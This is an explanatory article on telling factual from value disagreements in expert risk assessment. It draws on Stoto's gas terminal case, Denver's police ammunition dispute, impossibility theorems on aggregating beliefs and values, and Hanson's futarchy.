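# Separating value disagreements from factual disagreements in expert risk assessment

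## What it means to separate disputes about facts from disputes about values

Risk assessment is the practice of estimating how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Governments ask for such estimates before they license a gas terminal, approve a chemical or evacuate the slopes of a volcano. To make the decision, someone still has to weigh the harm against the cost of avoiding it. In *What to Do When the Experts Disagree*, Stoto (1982) argued that engineers and scientists are better than other people at telling others how safe a facility is, but no better at deciding whether it is safe enough.

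A factual disagreement is about what is the case, what will happen, or what causes what. Two engineers who give different probabilities for the same accident disagree about facts, even though neither can look up the answer. A value disagreement is about how good or bad the outcomes are, who should bear them, or how much risk is acceptable. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) illustrates the difference with a planned nuclear plant. How many cancers a year the radiation will cause is a factual question, and how many cancers people should accept in exchange for the electricity is a value question.

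The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* describes a similar, earlier distinction. Stevenson, an American philosopher, separated disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. In one of his examples, a boy agrees with his mother about the dangers of football but wants to play anyway. Most disputes involve both kinds of disagreement. In Stevenson's example of a wage dispute, a union and a company want different things, but they may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen and how much the company could pay and still make a profit.

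People in a dispute do not always say which parts concern facts and which concern values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract arguments from podcast interviews about AI and label each premise by type. Speakers left about 43% of their value premises unstated, compared with 9% of their factual ones. The software inferred the unstated premises by assuming that the speakers meant to be coherent, so these percentages may be imprecise. Still, a listener who counts only stated arguments will tend to hear more about facts than about values.

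### The precaution rule

A simple rule from decision theory shows where each kind of disagreement enters a choice. Take the precaution if the probability of the harm, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of the precaution:

p × L > C

Dividing both sides by L gives p > C/L, so C/L is the probability above which the precaution is worth its cost. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, call it the cost-loss ratio and use it to study when forecasters should issue warnings. The rule makes three assumptions, none of which fully holds in real choices: that the precaution works completely, that it costs the same whether or not the harm would have occurred, and that only the expected loss matters.

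Suppose a town is considering a precaution against an accident, and the precaution's drawbacks total 2 in whatever units residents use to compare good and bad outcomes. Four residents agree on that total and on what the accident would physically do, but they may disagree about how likely the accident is and how bad it would be.

| Resident | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss | Threshold | Takes the precaution? |
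|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 100 | 5 | 2% | Yes |
| Ben | 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 | 2% | No |
| Cara | 5% | 20 | 1 | 10% | No |
| Dev | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.2% | Yes |

Ana and Ben differ over facts. They would mind the accident equally, but Ben thinks it is only a tenth as likely as Ana does. Ana and Cara differ over values. They expect the same accident with the same probability, but Cara minds it less. Dev votes the same way as Ana, although he disagrees with her about both the facts and the values behind the vote.

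This example depends on Ana and Cara agreeing about the physical consequences. If Cara's loss were 20 because she expected fewer deaths, her disagreement with Ana would be factual. In practice, a "loss" figure usually combines an estimate of what would happen with a judgment of how much it matters, and an analyst has to separate the two before using the rule this way.

### The substitution test

We can find out whether disagreement about facts or about values drives a policy dispute by asking whether one party would favor a different policy if they accepted the other's probabilities but kept their own values. Stevenson's chess example has the same form. An expert opens weakly against a novice, and an onlooker wonders whether the expert thinks the move is strong or is being kind. The onlooker can imagine varying either the expert's beliefs or his wish to win while holding the other constant.

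Ben would take the precaution if he accepted Ana's probability of 5%, so their dispute is about facts. Cara already accepts that probability, so substituting it would not change her decision. Cara and Dev reach opposite decisions, and Cara would still decline the precaution at Dev's 0.5%, while Dev would still take it at Cara's 5%. Research that brought them to the same probability would therefore not settle their dispute, though an observer might blame the tenfold difference between their estimates.

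Settling a factual question can start a policy dispute as well as end one. Ana and Dev both support the precaution, but if new evidence persuaded Ana that Dev's estimate of 0.5% was right, she would no longer support it, and the two would disagree about policy.

The swap has to be done in both directions because the results can differ. Suppose a fifth resident, Eli, has a probability of 0.5% and a loss of 20. Giving Eli Ana's 5% raises his expected loss only to 1, and he still declines. Giving Ana Eli's 0.5% lowers her expected loss to 0.5, and she changes her mind. Eli would act only if both his probability and his values changed, while a change in either would stop Ana. Facts and values both contribute to their dispute, and a single swap would have missed one of them.

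### Where the probabilities come from

For a common harm, such as a car crash, an analyst can count past cases. A rare or new harm may have almost none, so the analyst turns to elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability judgments from experts. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan uses a colleague's drive to the airport to show why the structure helps. When asked for the longest time the drive could take, the colleague answers 45 minutes. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers a trip of 60 minutes and a missed flight, and he raises his maximum to 65.

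Experts need to state probabilities as numbers because words hide disagreement. Morgan reports that when members of a committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency put figures on the word "likely", the lowest probability they attached to it varied by a factor of about ten thousand. Two members could have signed the same sentence about a cancer risk while having very different probabilities in mind.

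Aggregation combines several experts' estimates into one. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, distinguishes mathematical aggregation, which uses a formula, from behavioural aggregation, in which the experts talk and then make a joint judgment. The choice of formula can decide the policy. The ordinary average of Ana's 5% and Ben's 0.5% is 2.75%, above their shared 2% threshold. Their geometric mean, which Stoto considers more natural when the order of magnitude is the main question, is about 1.6%, below the threshold. Neither Ana nor Ben believes either figure. Morgan generally prefers to show decision-makers the range of expert judgment rather than combine it, especially where the experts rely on very different models of the science.

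Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. By the definition in Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*, events that a calibrated expert gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Experts often miss this mark. In some of the studies that O'Hagan describes, people gave ranges that they were 95% sure contained the true value, and as few as 65% of the ranges did. (He adds that the researchers may have favoured questions with surprising answers, which would make the experts look worse than they are.)

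Ana and Ben's dispute is factual, but waiting to see whether the accident happens may not settle it. If it happens next year, Ben can fairly reply that he never called it impossible. Calibration is assessed across many judgments, so one event provides little evidence about it.

### Three claims about what an institution can do

Stoto was writing about a dispute over a liquefied natural gas terminal that a company owned by two California utilities wanted to build at Point Conception in the 1970s. A large leak there could form a drifting cloud of flammable gas. The company commissioned a risk study from Science Applications, the state's utility regulator commissioned another from the consultancy Arthur D. Little, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission did its own. Arthur D. Little's estimate of the yearly chance of an accident killing ten or more people was about 450 times that of Science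 Applications. The federal commission did not report that figure.

Stoto calls much of the confusion spurious because the experts were describing different situations. The federal commission counted only ship accidents, while the two firms also counted accidents in transfer and storage. The commission assumed that 15 people lived close enough to be at risk, and Science Applications assumed 90. Nobody could correct such mismatches afterwards without redoing most of the calculations, so Stoto wanted the experts to agree on the situation and the units before they started.

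He proposed an impartial board to arrange this. It would coordinate the experts in advance, then compare their results, translate them into plain English and define the range of "reasonable" assessments. The parties would argue from that common information, and their remaining differences would reflect how they valued the alternatives. The proposal combines three claims:

1. Experts can produce comparable assessments, meaning assessments that answer the same question, under the same conditions and on the same scale, so that a difference between them is a real difference of judgment.
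2. An impartial coordinating body, an organisation with no side in the policy dispute that sets the questions and methods and reports what the experts find, can bring this about.
3. What then remains between the parties is a dispute about values.

Stoto had only modest evidence that such a body would work. The Dutch and Scottish authorities had each commissioned a single gas terminal study that both sides used. In West Germany, a working group of a standing advisory committee reviewed every study of a proposed terminal at Wilhelmshaven and reached a consensus, but four of its five members had already taken part in the decision process. The West German case shows that a committee can agree, but it is weaker evidence that an impartial one would.

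### Why comparable assessments can still disagree

The claim about values does not follow from the other two. Experts can answer the same question by the same method and still give different probabilities, as they did in Stoto's own case, Point Conception. All three teams built their models of the gas cloud from the same data on small spills. In two of the models the cloud travelled further as the wind dropped, but in the Science Applications model it travelled less far. Nobody had hard data on the chance that a person caught in the cloud would ignite it. The federal commission put it at 0.0025 and Science Applications at 0.1, a fortyfold difference. Both disagreements could have remained even if a board had given every team the same ships, tanks and neighbours.

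In something close to a direct trial, Stoto also asked two colleagues, both familiar with the three reports, for the yearly probability of an accident killing ten or more people. He used established elicitation methods and converted one set of answers so that the two could be compared. The estimates differed by about a factor of ten. Stoto took this as a sign that the process was reliable, and the difference is small compared with a 450-fold gap. But two people are a very small sample, and a tenfold difference is as large as the whole disagreement between Ana and Ben.

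His remedy was the reasonable range. A party that relies on a figure outside it loses credibility, and if every figure inside it leads to the same decision, the experts can stop. Suppose the board finds that any probability from 0.5% to 5% is reasonable. Cara's threshold of 10% is above the range and Dev's 0.2% is below it, so no reasonable estimate would change either one's position, and their dispute is about values. Ana and Ben share a threshold of 2%, which is inside the range, so they can both cite the board's report, both be reasonable, and still disagree about facts. A board can guarantee that only values divide the parties when no party's threshold falls within the range.

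Values can also influence the probabilities themselves. Arthur D. Little counted everyone inside a burning gas cloud as a casualty, because survival in fireproof buildings was hard to model and a terminal judged safe under that assumption would surely be safe. Choosing to overestimate casualties is partly a judgment about which mistake is worse. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) accepts that scientific judgment is value-laden and advises analysts to keep facts and values apart as far as they can. Mazur and colleagues consider partial separation enough, because values can stay in factual statements without causing trouble if all sides share them or if they are too subtle to affect a practical decision. A value left in a factual statement becomes a problem when removing it would change someone's policy.

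### What "reasonable" could mean

The width of the range depends on the standard an assessment must meet to be included, and there are at least four possible standards. One is coherence, which requires the numbers to obey the laws of probability. If Ana gives the accident a 5% chance, she must give its absence 95%. This standard excludes muddled assessments but very few that someone is determined to defend, and Ana and Ben both meet it easily.

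Responsiveness to evidence is a more demanding requirement. Morgan says a subjective probability should draw on all the evidence a person has, and should approach the observed frequency when data on identical repeated events are plentiful. No such data exist for a proposed terminal, so honest experts can still give very different probabilities.

An assessment might instead count as reasonable if informed peers could defend it, or if its author has been accurate in the past. Past accuracy is an attractive test because outsiders can check it without taking a side in the science, but it requires earlier forecasts whose outcomes are known. Stoto warned that an expert's record is exceptionally hard to judge when the forecasts concern very small probabilities. Neither a careful expert nor a careless one is likely to see an event that has one chance in 100 million of happening each year.

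## The Denver police ammunition dispute

In 1974 the Denver Police Department decided to change its handgun ammunition. The police complained that the conventional round-nosed bullet had too little "stopping effectiveness", so a person hit by one might still shoot back. Their chief recommended a hollow-point bullet. Supporters said it flattened on impact, so it would stop people more reliably, penetrate less deeply and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that hollow-points were just dum-dums, the expanding bullets that international law forbids in war, and that they caused far worse injuries. The proposed *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974) would have barred their use.

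Public hearings followed, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) describes what went wrong, drawing on a 1976 *Science* article by Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist at the University of Colorado, and Leonard Adelman. Everyone argued for or against particular bullets, but calling a bullet the best combines a claim about what it does to a body with a claim about what police bullets ought to do. Policymakers and ballistics experts each ended up acting as amateurs in the other's field. When an expert opposed the hollow-point, a listener could not tell whether he expected worse injuries than the police did or gave more weight to avoiding them.

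### Dividing the work

Hammond and Adelman gave the value questions and the factual questions to different people. They first learned from the policymakers what mattered in a bullet, and identified three dimensions: stopping effectiveness (the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated real bullets on each dimension. The experts no longer had to say which bullet Denver should buy, and using the same dimensions for every bullet made their ratings comparable.

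The procedure also needed weights for how much each dimension should count. Hammond had pioneered a way of finding them, now known as judgment analysis. People judge a series of cases described by the same few features, and an analyst uses regression, a statistical method, to find the weights that best reproduce their judgments. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes a study in which 81 British judges decided 41 hypothetical bail cases. Each case had nine features, such as the seriousness of the offence, and seven of the cases were repeats that tested the judges' consistency. With ammunition, the cases would be hypothetical bullets. If an official's scores fell sharply whenever the danger to bystanders rose, the analyst would infer that the official gave that danger a large weight.

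Asking people for their weights would be simpler, but they may not know them. In a 1954 study by one of Hammond's students, clinicians could not accurately state the weights behind their own judgments. Later researchers found that people do better when they only have to pick their weights from a list.

Denver's policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested that all three dimensions count equally. A weighted sum then joins the two halves of the work:

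score = w₁ × stopping + w₂ × injury + w₃ × bystanders

The experts supply the ratings, and the policymakers supply the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. The ratings are scaled here so that a higher number is always better. This procedure keeps facts and values separate until the last step, although theorems on combining beliefs and values show that groups cannot always separate them so cleanly.

The winning bullet had more stopping effectiveness than the one Denver's police were using, and it was less likely to injure people seriously or to threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the police had recommended. Hammond and Adelman reported that the city council and all the other parties had accepted it and that the police were already using it.

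The experts' ratings had removed much of the apparent conflict between protecting officers and limiting injury to the people they shoot. Stopping effectiveness depended mainly on the width of the entry wound, while serious injury and danger to bystanders depended mainly on how far the bullet penetrated. One bullet could therefore be both more effective and less dangerous than another. By the substitution test, a good part of the dispute was factual, because an opponent who accepted these ratings could support a new bullet without caring any less about injuries.

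### What equal weights assumed

Suppose experts rate two hypothetical bullets from 0 to 10 on each dimension, with higher numbers better. The last two columns give each bullet's overall score under two sets of weights.

| Bullet | Stopping | Avoiding serious injury | Sparing bystanders | Score with weights ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | Score with weights ½, ¼, ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
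| Y | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6.3 | 6.0 |

Y scores higher when the three dimensions have equal weights, and X scores higher when stopping effectiveness gets half the total. If the other two dimensions share the remaining weight equally, X overtakes Y once the weight on stopping effectiveness passes three sevenths, or about 43%. An official who gives it 10% and one who gives it 40% have very different values, but both choose Y. Nobody disputes the ratings, so a disagreement between an official at 40% and another at 50% is purely about values.

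Either set of weights could be called neutral. In Denver, the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders rose and fell almost exactly together, so the two dimensions were nearly a single quantity, harm. Weighting all three dimensions equally therefore gave harm two thirds of the total weight. If an analyst had merged the two harm dimensions before weighting equally, harm would have received one half, and the choice would have changed from Y to X.

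The effect of the weights also depends on how the measures are scaled. Dawes points out that equal weighting is nonsensical until the analyst has standardised the measures by expressing each one relative to its spread across the options. But if the bullets on the list hardly differ in their danger to bystanders, standardising magnifies those small differences until they count as much as large differences in stopping effectiveness. Adding a few unusual bullets to the list could then change how much one dimension counts against another, even though nobody's values had changed.

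Dawes had good evidence that equal weights work well for prediction. When researchers predicted the first-year grades of psychology graduate students at Illinois, an equally weighted formula had a correlation of 0.60 with the actual grades, while human judges averaged 0.33. Those predictions could be checked against grades, but no comparable outcome can show that a city has put the wrong weight on injuries. The success of equal weights in prediction is therefore little reason to use them in a choice about values.

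He also notes that changing the weights often makes little difference to the results, provided the measures do not conflict. Only eight of Denver's candidate bullets were on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other bullet was at least as good on both stopping effectiveness and harm and better on one of them. Any sensible weights would have ranked one of those eight first. But among the eight, a bullet that was better at stopping people was necessarily worse on harm, so the measures conflicted and the ranking could depend on the weights.

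Denver could reach a decision despite the disagreement over weights because the old bullet was so poor. Suppose it scores 4, 3 and 3 on the scale above. It loses to both X and Y whatever the weights, so two officials who could never agree on the weights could still agree to replace it. Denver's chosen bullet likewise beat the old one on all three dimensions. The choice between the new bullet and its rivals on the frontier could still depend on values. Equal weighting determined that choice, but it did not resolve the disagreement.

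### False agreement and false disagreement

The parties in Denver all accepted the same bullet, but people can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, trace two related terms to a 1985 work by Hammond and Grassia. In false agreement, people reach the same verdict although they disagree in principle. In false disagreement, they agree in principle but reach different verdicts because they apply their principles inconsistently.

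When two features are correlated, people with different values are likely to seem to agree. A Denver official who cared only about the person shot would rank the bullets almost identically to one who cared only about bystanders, because the ratings for these two harms moved almost exactly together. The two officials might believe that they shared a policy. They would discover their disagreement if a manufacturer produced a bullet that was safe for bystanders but caused terrible wounds.

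For false disagreement, Hammond's school had an equation. Leaving out a term for whatever the regression models miss, it is:

agreement = G × R₁ × R₂

Agreement is the correlation between two people's judgments across many cases. G measures how similar their underlying policies are, and R₁ and R₂ measure how consistently each person applies their own. Two officials with identical policies (G = 1) and a consistency of 0.8 each would have an agreement of only 0.64. Two perfectly consistent officials whose policies differed (G = 0.64) would have the same agreement, so someone who saw only the verdicts could not tell the two pairs apart.

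Hammond's colleague Berndt Brehmer found that inconsistent judgment can keep a conflict going after the differences that caused it have mostly gone. In the standard experiment, researchers trained two people to solve the same kind of problem by different rules, then brought them together without telling them that their rules differed. For each new problem, the two gave separate answers, discussed any difference until they agreed on a joint answer, and then privately reconsidered. Over many rounds their rules became more alike, but they disagreed almost as much as before. They gave up their old rules faster than they learned to apply new ones, so their judgments became inconsistent.

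Unlike choices of values, these problems usually had right answers, so the effect may not be the same size in a city council. Even so, some of the disagreement that remains once experts have made their assessments comparable may come from inconsistency rather than values. Neither better evidence nor a compromise over values would remove that inconsistency. A formula helps because it applies the same weights to every bullet. Hammond and Brehmer also built a computer program, POLICY, that let people compare their weights, change them and see how the changes affected the conflict.

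### Uncertainty and the two kinds of error

The Denver formula uses one rating for each bullet on each dimension, so it cannot represent an expert's doubt about a rating or disagreement between experts. Hammond later came to see handling doubt as central to separating facts from values. In *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge* (1992), he, Harvey and Hastie argued that policymakers waste scientific knowledge because they overlook existing methods for coping with uncertainty in scientific judgments. They held that applying these methods is as necessary as doing more research, and that failing to apply them confuses fact with value, or truth with justice.

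Suppose a ballistics expert is 70% confident that a certain bullet would endanger bystanders. If she reports only that the bullet is "unsafe", she mixes a value judgment into her finding, because she has decided for the city that a 30% chance of rejecting a safe bullet is acceptable. Reporting the 70% would let the council decide whether the risk is worth taking.

Hammond developed the point about justice in a 1996 book that Dhami and Mumpower summarise. When people must make a yes-or-no decision under uncertainty they cannot reduce in time, they can err by acting when they should not or by failing to act when they should. Guarding more strictly against one error makes the other more common, and the two usually harm different people. A city that insists on near-certainty that a bullet is harmless to bystanders may leave its officers with a weaker one. Ballistics experts can estimate how often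 each error would happen, but the council still has to decide who should bear the greater risk.

### Why Denver was a favourable case

Most of the evidence that the procedure worked comes from people who believed in it. Hammond and Adelman reported the city's acceptance themselves, Dawes used the story to promote simple formulas, and Mumpower had been Hammond's co-author. Dawes, like Dhami and Mumpower, judges success by whether the parties accepted the bullet. None of them reports whether it injured fewer people once it was in use.

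Hammond and Adelman, who wrote against the proposed science court for settling factual disputes, did much of what Stoto later wanted from an impartial board. They set the questions, collected the experts' answers and combined the results. When the policymakers failed to agree on values, Hammond and Adelman also proposed the weights. This was a value judgment, which a board confined to facts could not make, and it was adopted because everyone could accept the result.

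The choice of dimensions also affected the outcome. Policymakers supplied the three dimensions, which seems right for a question of values, but an objection that fit none of them could not affect the score. For example, someone might have thought that police should never use a kind of bullet forbidden in war, and no weight on injury or risk to bystanders could express that objection. The dimensions also left out who was likely to be shot, which matters to anyone who fears that police will shoot members of some groups more often than others.

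Denver was also choosing among existing products, which a laboratory could test, unlike a gas terminal that did not yet exist. In September 1973, a federal programme contracted with the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories to study police ammunition. According to the National Institute of Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice's *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, the work included a model of how handgun bullets incapacitate people. But stopping effectiveness proved hard to measure. Critics later objected that the federal government's index of incapacitation relied on the size of the temporary cavity that a bullet opens in the body. Most human tissue is elastic enough to stretch around such a cavity without serious damage, so a large cavity does not necessarily incapacitate a person.

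## Combining beliefs and values separately

Denver's weighted sum used ratings from ballistics experts and weights from officials. Economists have studied the general form of this procedure, in which a group combines its members' beliefs into one set of probabilities and their values into one set of values, then picks the option with the highest expected value. They found that the procedure can reject an option that every member prefers.

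*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the problem with a duel. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight, but either can still back down. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. With those values, a man should fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five sixths, or about 83%. If each puts his own chance at 90%, each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from the duel, so both want to fight.

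| | Chance that Felix wins | Value if Felix wins | Value if George wins | Expected value of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felix | 90% | 1 | −5 | 0.4 |
| George | 10% | −5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Averaged beliefs and values | 50% | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The bottom row shows the expected value of the duel calculated from the average of the two men's beliefs and the average of their values. It is −2, below the 0 from not fighting, so the group rejects the duel. If the group averaged the two men's expected values instead, it would get 0.4 and approve the duel.

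The 50% hardly matters here, because one man dies whoever wins. The averaged value is −2 either way, so no probability could make the duel attractive to the group. The substitution test shows that the men agree to fight only because they have different beliefs about who will win. If George accepted Felix's probabilities, he would expect 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.4 and refuse to fight.

### Two impossibility results

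Perhaps a cleverer rule than averaging would avoid the problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, proved that no acceptable one exists. Write pᵢ for the probabilities that member i gives to the possible states of the world, uᵢ for the values (economists say utilities) that member i gives to outcomes, and p₀ and u₀ for the group's. They assumed four things:

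- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs: p₀ = F(p₁, …, pₙ).
- The group's values depend only on the members' values: u₀ = G(u₁, …, uₙ).
- If all the members hold the same beliefs, so does the group: F(p, …, p) = p.
- The group never chooses an option when every member prefers another one.

Under these conditions the rule for beliefs must be dictatorial, meaning that the group always adopts the probabilities of one member, k, whatever the others think: F(p₁, …, pₙ) = pₖ. Averaging is not dictatorial because it violates the last condition, as it did in the duel example.

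Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result without assuming that beliefs and values go through separate rules. He took a single group, with whatever beliefs and values its members happen to have, and an observer who wants to summarise their preferences in one ranking. The observer must be Bayesian, as the members are, which means scoring each option a by its expected utility:

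E₀(a) = Σ p₀(s) × u₀(a(s))

The sum runs over the states s, and a(s) is the outcome of option a in state s. The observer must also respect unanimity, which economists call the Pareto principle. This means that if Eᵢ(a) > Eᵢ(b) for every member i, then E₀(a) > E₀(b).

Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* sets out the consequence for two members, where it is starkest. If their probabilities differ, and neither one's utilities are just the other's stretched, shifted or reversed, the observer has to copy one member's beliefs and values outright. The same result for larger groups requires stronger assumptions about how much the members differ. A stricter Pareto principle, which tells the observer to prefer option a to option b whenever at least one member does and no member prefers b, makes the task impossible. Even copying one member fails, because that member will sometimes be indifferent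 when another is not.

The results hold because the Pareto principle requires the observer's score for an option to be a weighted sum of the members' scores, and such a sum usually cannot be split into one set of probabilities and one set of values. Suppose Felix and George have equal weight and the better shot always wins. In the state where Felix is the better shot, the outcome "Felix wins" adds ½ × 0.9 × 1 − ½ × 0.1 × 5 = 0.2 to the duel's score. The theory also covers options that nobody could offer, such as one in which Felix wins although George is the better shot. In that state, "Felix wins" would add ½ × 0.1 × 1 − ½ × 0.9 × 5 = −2.2. An observer with a single value for "Felix wins" multiplies it by the probability of each state. Probabilities are never negative, so the two products cannot have opposite signs. Other weights also fail, though less visibly, unless one man's weight is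 zero.

Mongin examines one solution, letting the observer value the same outcome differently in different states. Any sum with positive weights then works. But the 0.2 could now come from a likely state and a small value or from an unlikely state and a large one, so nobody could tell what the observer believes. This makes the solution useless to an institution whose purpose is to separate facts from values.

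### Unanimity for opposite reasons

Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) reports that most writers on the problem would rather give up the Pareto principle than the observer's rationality. The paper offers a more direct reason for giving up the principle, which is that people can prefer the same thing for conflicting reasons. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity.

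His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and newcomers that the old way of life will end, and they look forward to it. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to pay for it. The agreement is not a reason to oppose the bridge either. Gilboa and colleagues similarly say that the men's agreement does not justify the duel, but they do not say that the duel should be stopped.

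Spurious unanimity can persist even when everyone agrees on all the facts. In another version of the story, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but both vote for the bridge because each thinks its gain outweighs its loss. A risk assessment that settled every probability would not reveal this conflict.

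Gilboa and colleagues proposed a weaker unanimity condition. They call an option a lottery if all the members agree on the probabilities of its outcomes. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be indifferent too, but unanimity about other options does not bind it. They proved that this restricted condition holds exactly when, apart from an irrelevant constant in the utilities,

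p₀ = v₁p₁ + … + vₙpₙ and u₀ = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ,

where the weights on beliefs, v₁ to vₙ, add up to 1. The condition therefore permits separate averaging. It does not rule out a dictator or even negative weights, which takes further conditions.

Surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities also restricts how a group can combine disputed ones. The proof begins with an event to which every member gives a 50% chance. Each member is indifferent between a prize if the event happens and the same prize if it does not, so the group must be indifferent too, and must also give the event a 50% chance. The model assumes a wide enough range of events that the group can match its members in all such cases only by taking a weighted sum of their probabilities.

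As in the duel, experts can agree on an action while disagreeing about both facts and values. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, imagines a decision-maker who consults Ann and Bill about two actions. The safe action has the same outcome in both states of the world, which Ann values at 0.9 and Bill at 0.8. The risky action has a different outcome in each state. Ann is 90% sure of the first state and values only its outcome, while Bill is 90% sure of the second and values only that one. Each expects 0.9 from the risky action, so Bill recommends it and Ann has no objection. Averaging their beliefs and values separately gives the risky action 0.5 and the safe one 0.85. A decision-maker who asked only for recommendations would not learn about the disagreements behind them.

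### Doubts about averaging beliefs

The restricted condition still makes some misleading agreements binding, and Mongin's paper had already described one. Suppose a tenth of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer who saw neither ball asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, because the number is even only if the other ball was white too. Someone who drew a black ball will answer 90%. If both answer 10%, every weighted average of their answers is 10%, but the observer can infer that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

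The two people in the urn example agree on the probability, so the restricted condition treats their agreement as genuine. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects to the condition for this reason, using Mongin and Pivato's name for such cases, "complementary ignorance". If the two heard each other's answers, each would realise that the other had drawn a white ball, and both would change their answer to 100%. A board that collects its experts' figures without letting them share their evidence risks making the same mistake.

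Another difficulty with averaging beliefs is that the result can depend on whether the group averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose Felix and George learn something that is nine times as likely if Felix is the better shot. If they average their beliefs and then update, they get a 90% chance that Felix is the better shot, but if each man updates first, the average is about 74%. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that, under mild conditions, a group can avoid such conflicts only by combining beliefs geometrically and values linearly.

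Economists of the "ex post" school separate the two tasks further. They apply the Pareto principle to the values people place on outcomes, and leave the observer to form probabilities from all the relevant evidence. Mongin objects that this gives the observer very little guidance on how to form those probabilities. That may not matter much to a risk board, since engineers and statisticians can give better guidance than welfare economists on estimating the chance of a gas leak.

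Gilboa and colleagues' theorem leaves open how much each person's values should count. Brandl defends a rule that rescales everyone's utilities so that the best outcome scores 1 and the worst 0, then adds them up. Like Denver's equal weights, this rule can be less even-handed than it sounds. If the scale covers only the outcomes of one decision, a neighbour who might die in a gas leak counts no more than a customer who would save a few dollars on heating.

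The impossibility results don't apply to Stoto's board if the parties accept its probabilities, because those results require members whose probabilities differ. When everyone shares the same probabilities, a weighted sum of their values never overrules a unanimous preference. But a party may keep trusting its own engineers, and combining the board's probabilities with the parties' values could then lead to a choice that every party opposes. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* offers a possible defence, which is to count unanimity only under beliefs that society can consider reasonable, much as Stoto wanted a board to define a reasonable range. No single belief about who will win would make both Felix and George want to fight, so their agreement would not count. Real parties might not accept being overruled on those grounds.

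### Futarchy

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) designed a form of government around the same division, which he calls futarchy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement afterwards. Speculators would bet on which policies would raise it, and a policy would become law when market prices clearly indicated that it would. Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he wants to change how democracy aggregates information but not how it judges values.

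The estimates would come from bets that are called off if a condition is not met. Suppose a government must decide whether to license a gas terminal, and it measures welfare on an index from 0 to 100. Speculators trade an asset that will pay $1 for each point on the index ten years from now. They trade it in two markets, one that refunds everyone unless the government licenses the terminal and one that refunds everyone unless it refuses. If the asset trades at $62 in the licensing market and $60 in the refusal market, the prices imply that the index will be two points higher with the terminal, so the government licenses it.

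Hanson argues for relying on prices because speculative markets have often beaten the alternatives. Betting markets came closer than major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons on US presidential elections, and they beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight. But these questions were much easier than whether to build a terminal, because they had answers within months and nobody had to estimate what would have happened under a different policy. Rare disasters would be harder still, because the price would barely respond to them. In the terminal example, a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that cut the index by 50 points would move the price by a two-hundredth of a cent.

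Futarchy can also overrule a unanimous preference, because it takes beliefs from the market and values from the welfare measure. If that measure counted both duellists equally, speculators would advise against the duel even if Felix and George both wanted it. The public's values enter only through the measure, so a concern it omits has no influence, like concerns outside Denver's three dimensions. Beliefs also count unequally, since people with more money can place larger bets.

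A more technical objection is that conditional prices may reflect correlation instead of the policy's effect. Hanson discusses this "decision selection bias" in *Conditional Markets*, where one running example is a decision about moving troops. Suppose that in tense times the chance of war is 60% if the troops stay and 40% if they move, and in calm times it is 10% if they stay and 5% if they move. Moving them always makes war less likely. But if commanders know whether times are tense and move troops only when they are, traders who don't know will price war at 40% if the troops move and 10% if they stay. Anyone who took those prices as advice would keep the troops where they are, even in tense times, when staying raises the chance of war from 40% to 60%.

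Hanson replies that such cases seem rare and that better design can avoid them. He would let decision-makers and their advisers trade, make clear when the decision will be made, and use prices from just before it. If the commanders traded on what they knew in tense times, the prices would move to 40% and 60% before anyone had to decide, and the advice would be right. This works only if insiders are willing to reveal what they know, and commanders may not be. Late prices can also be unreliable, because once everyone expects the troops to move, bets on what happens if they stay will almost certainly be void, and traders have little reason to get that price right.

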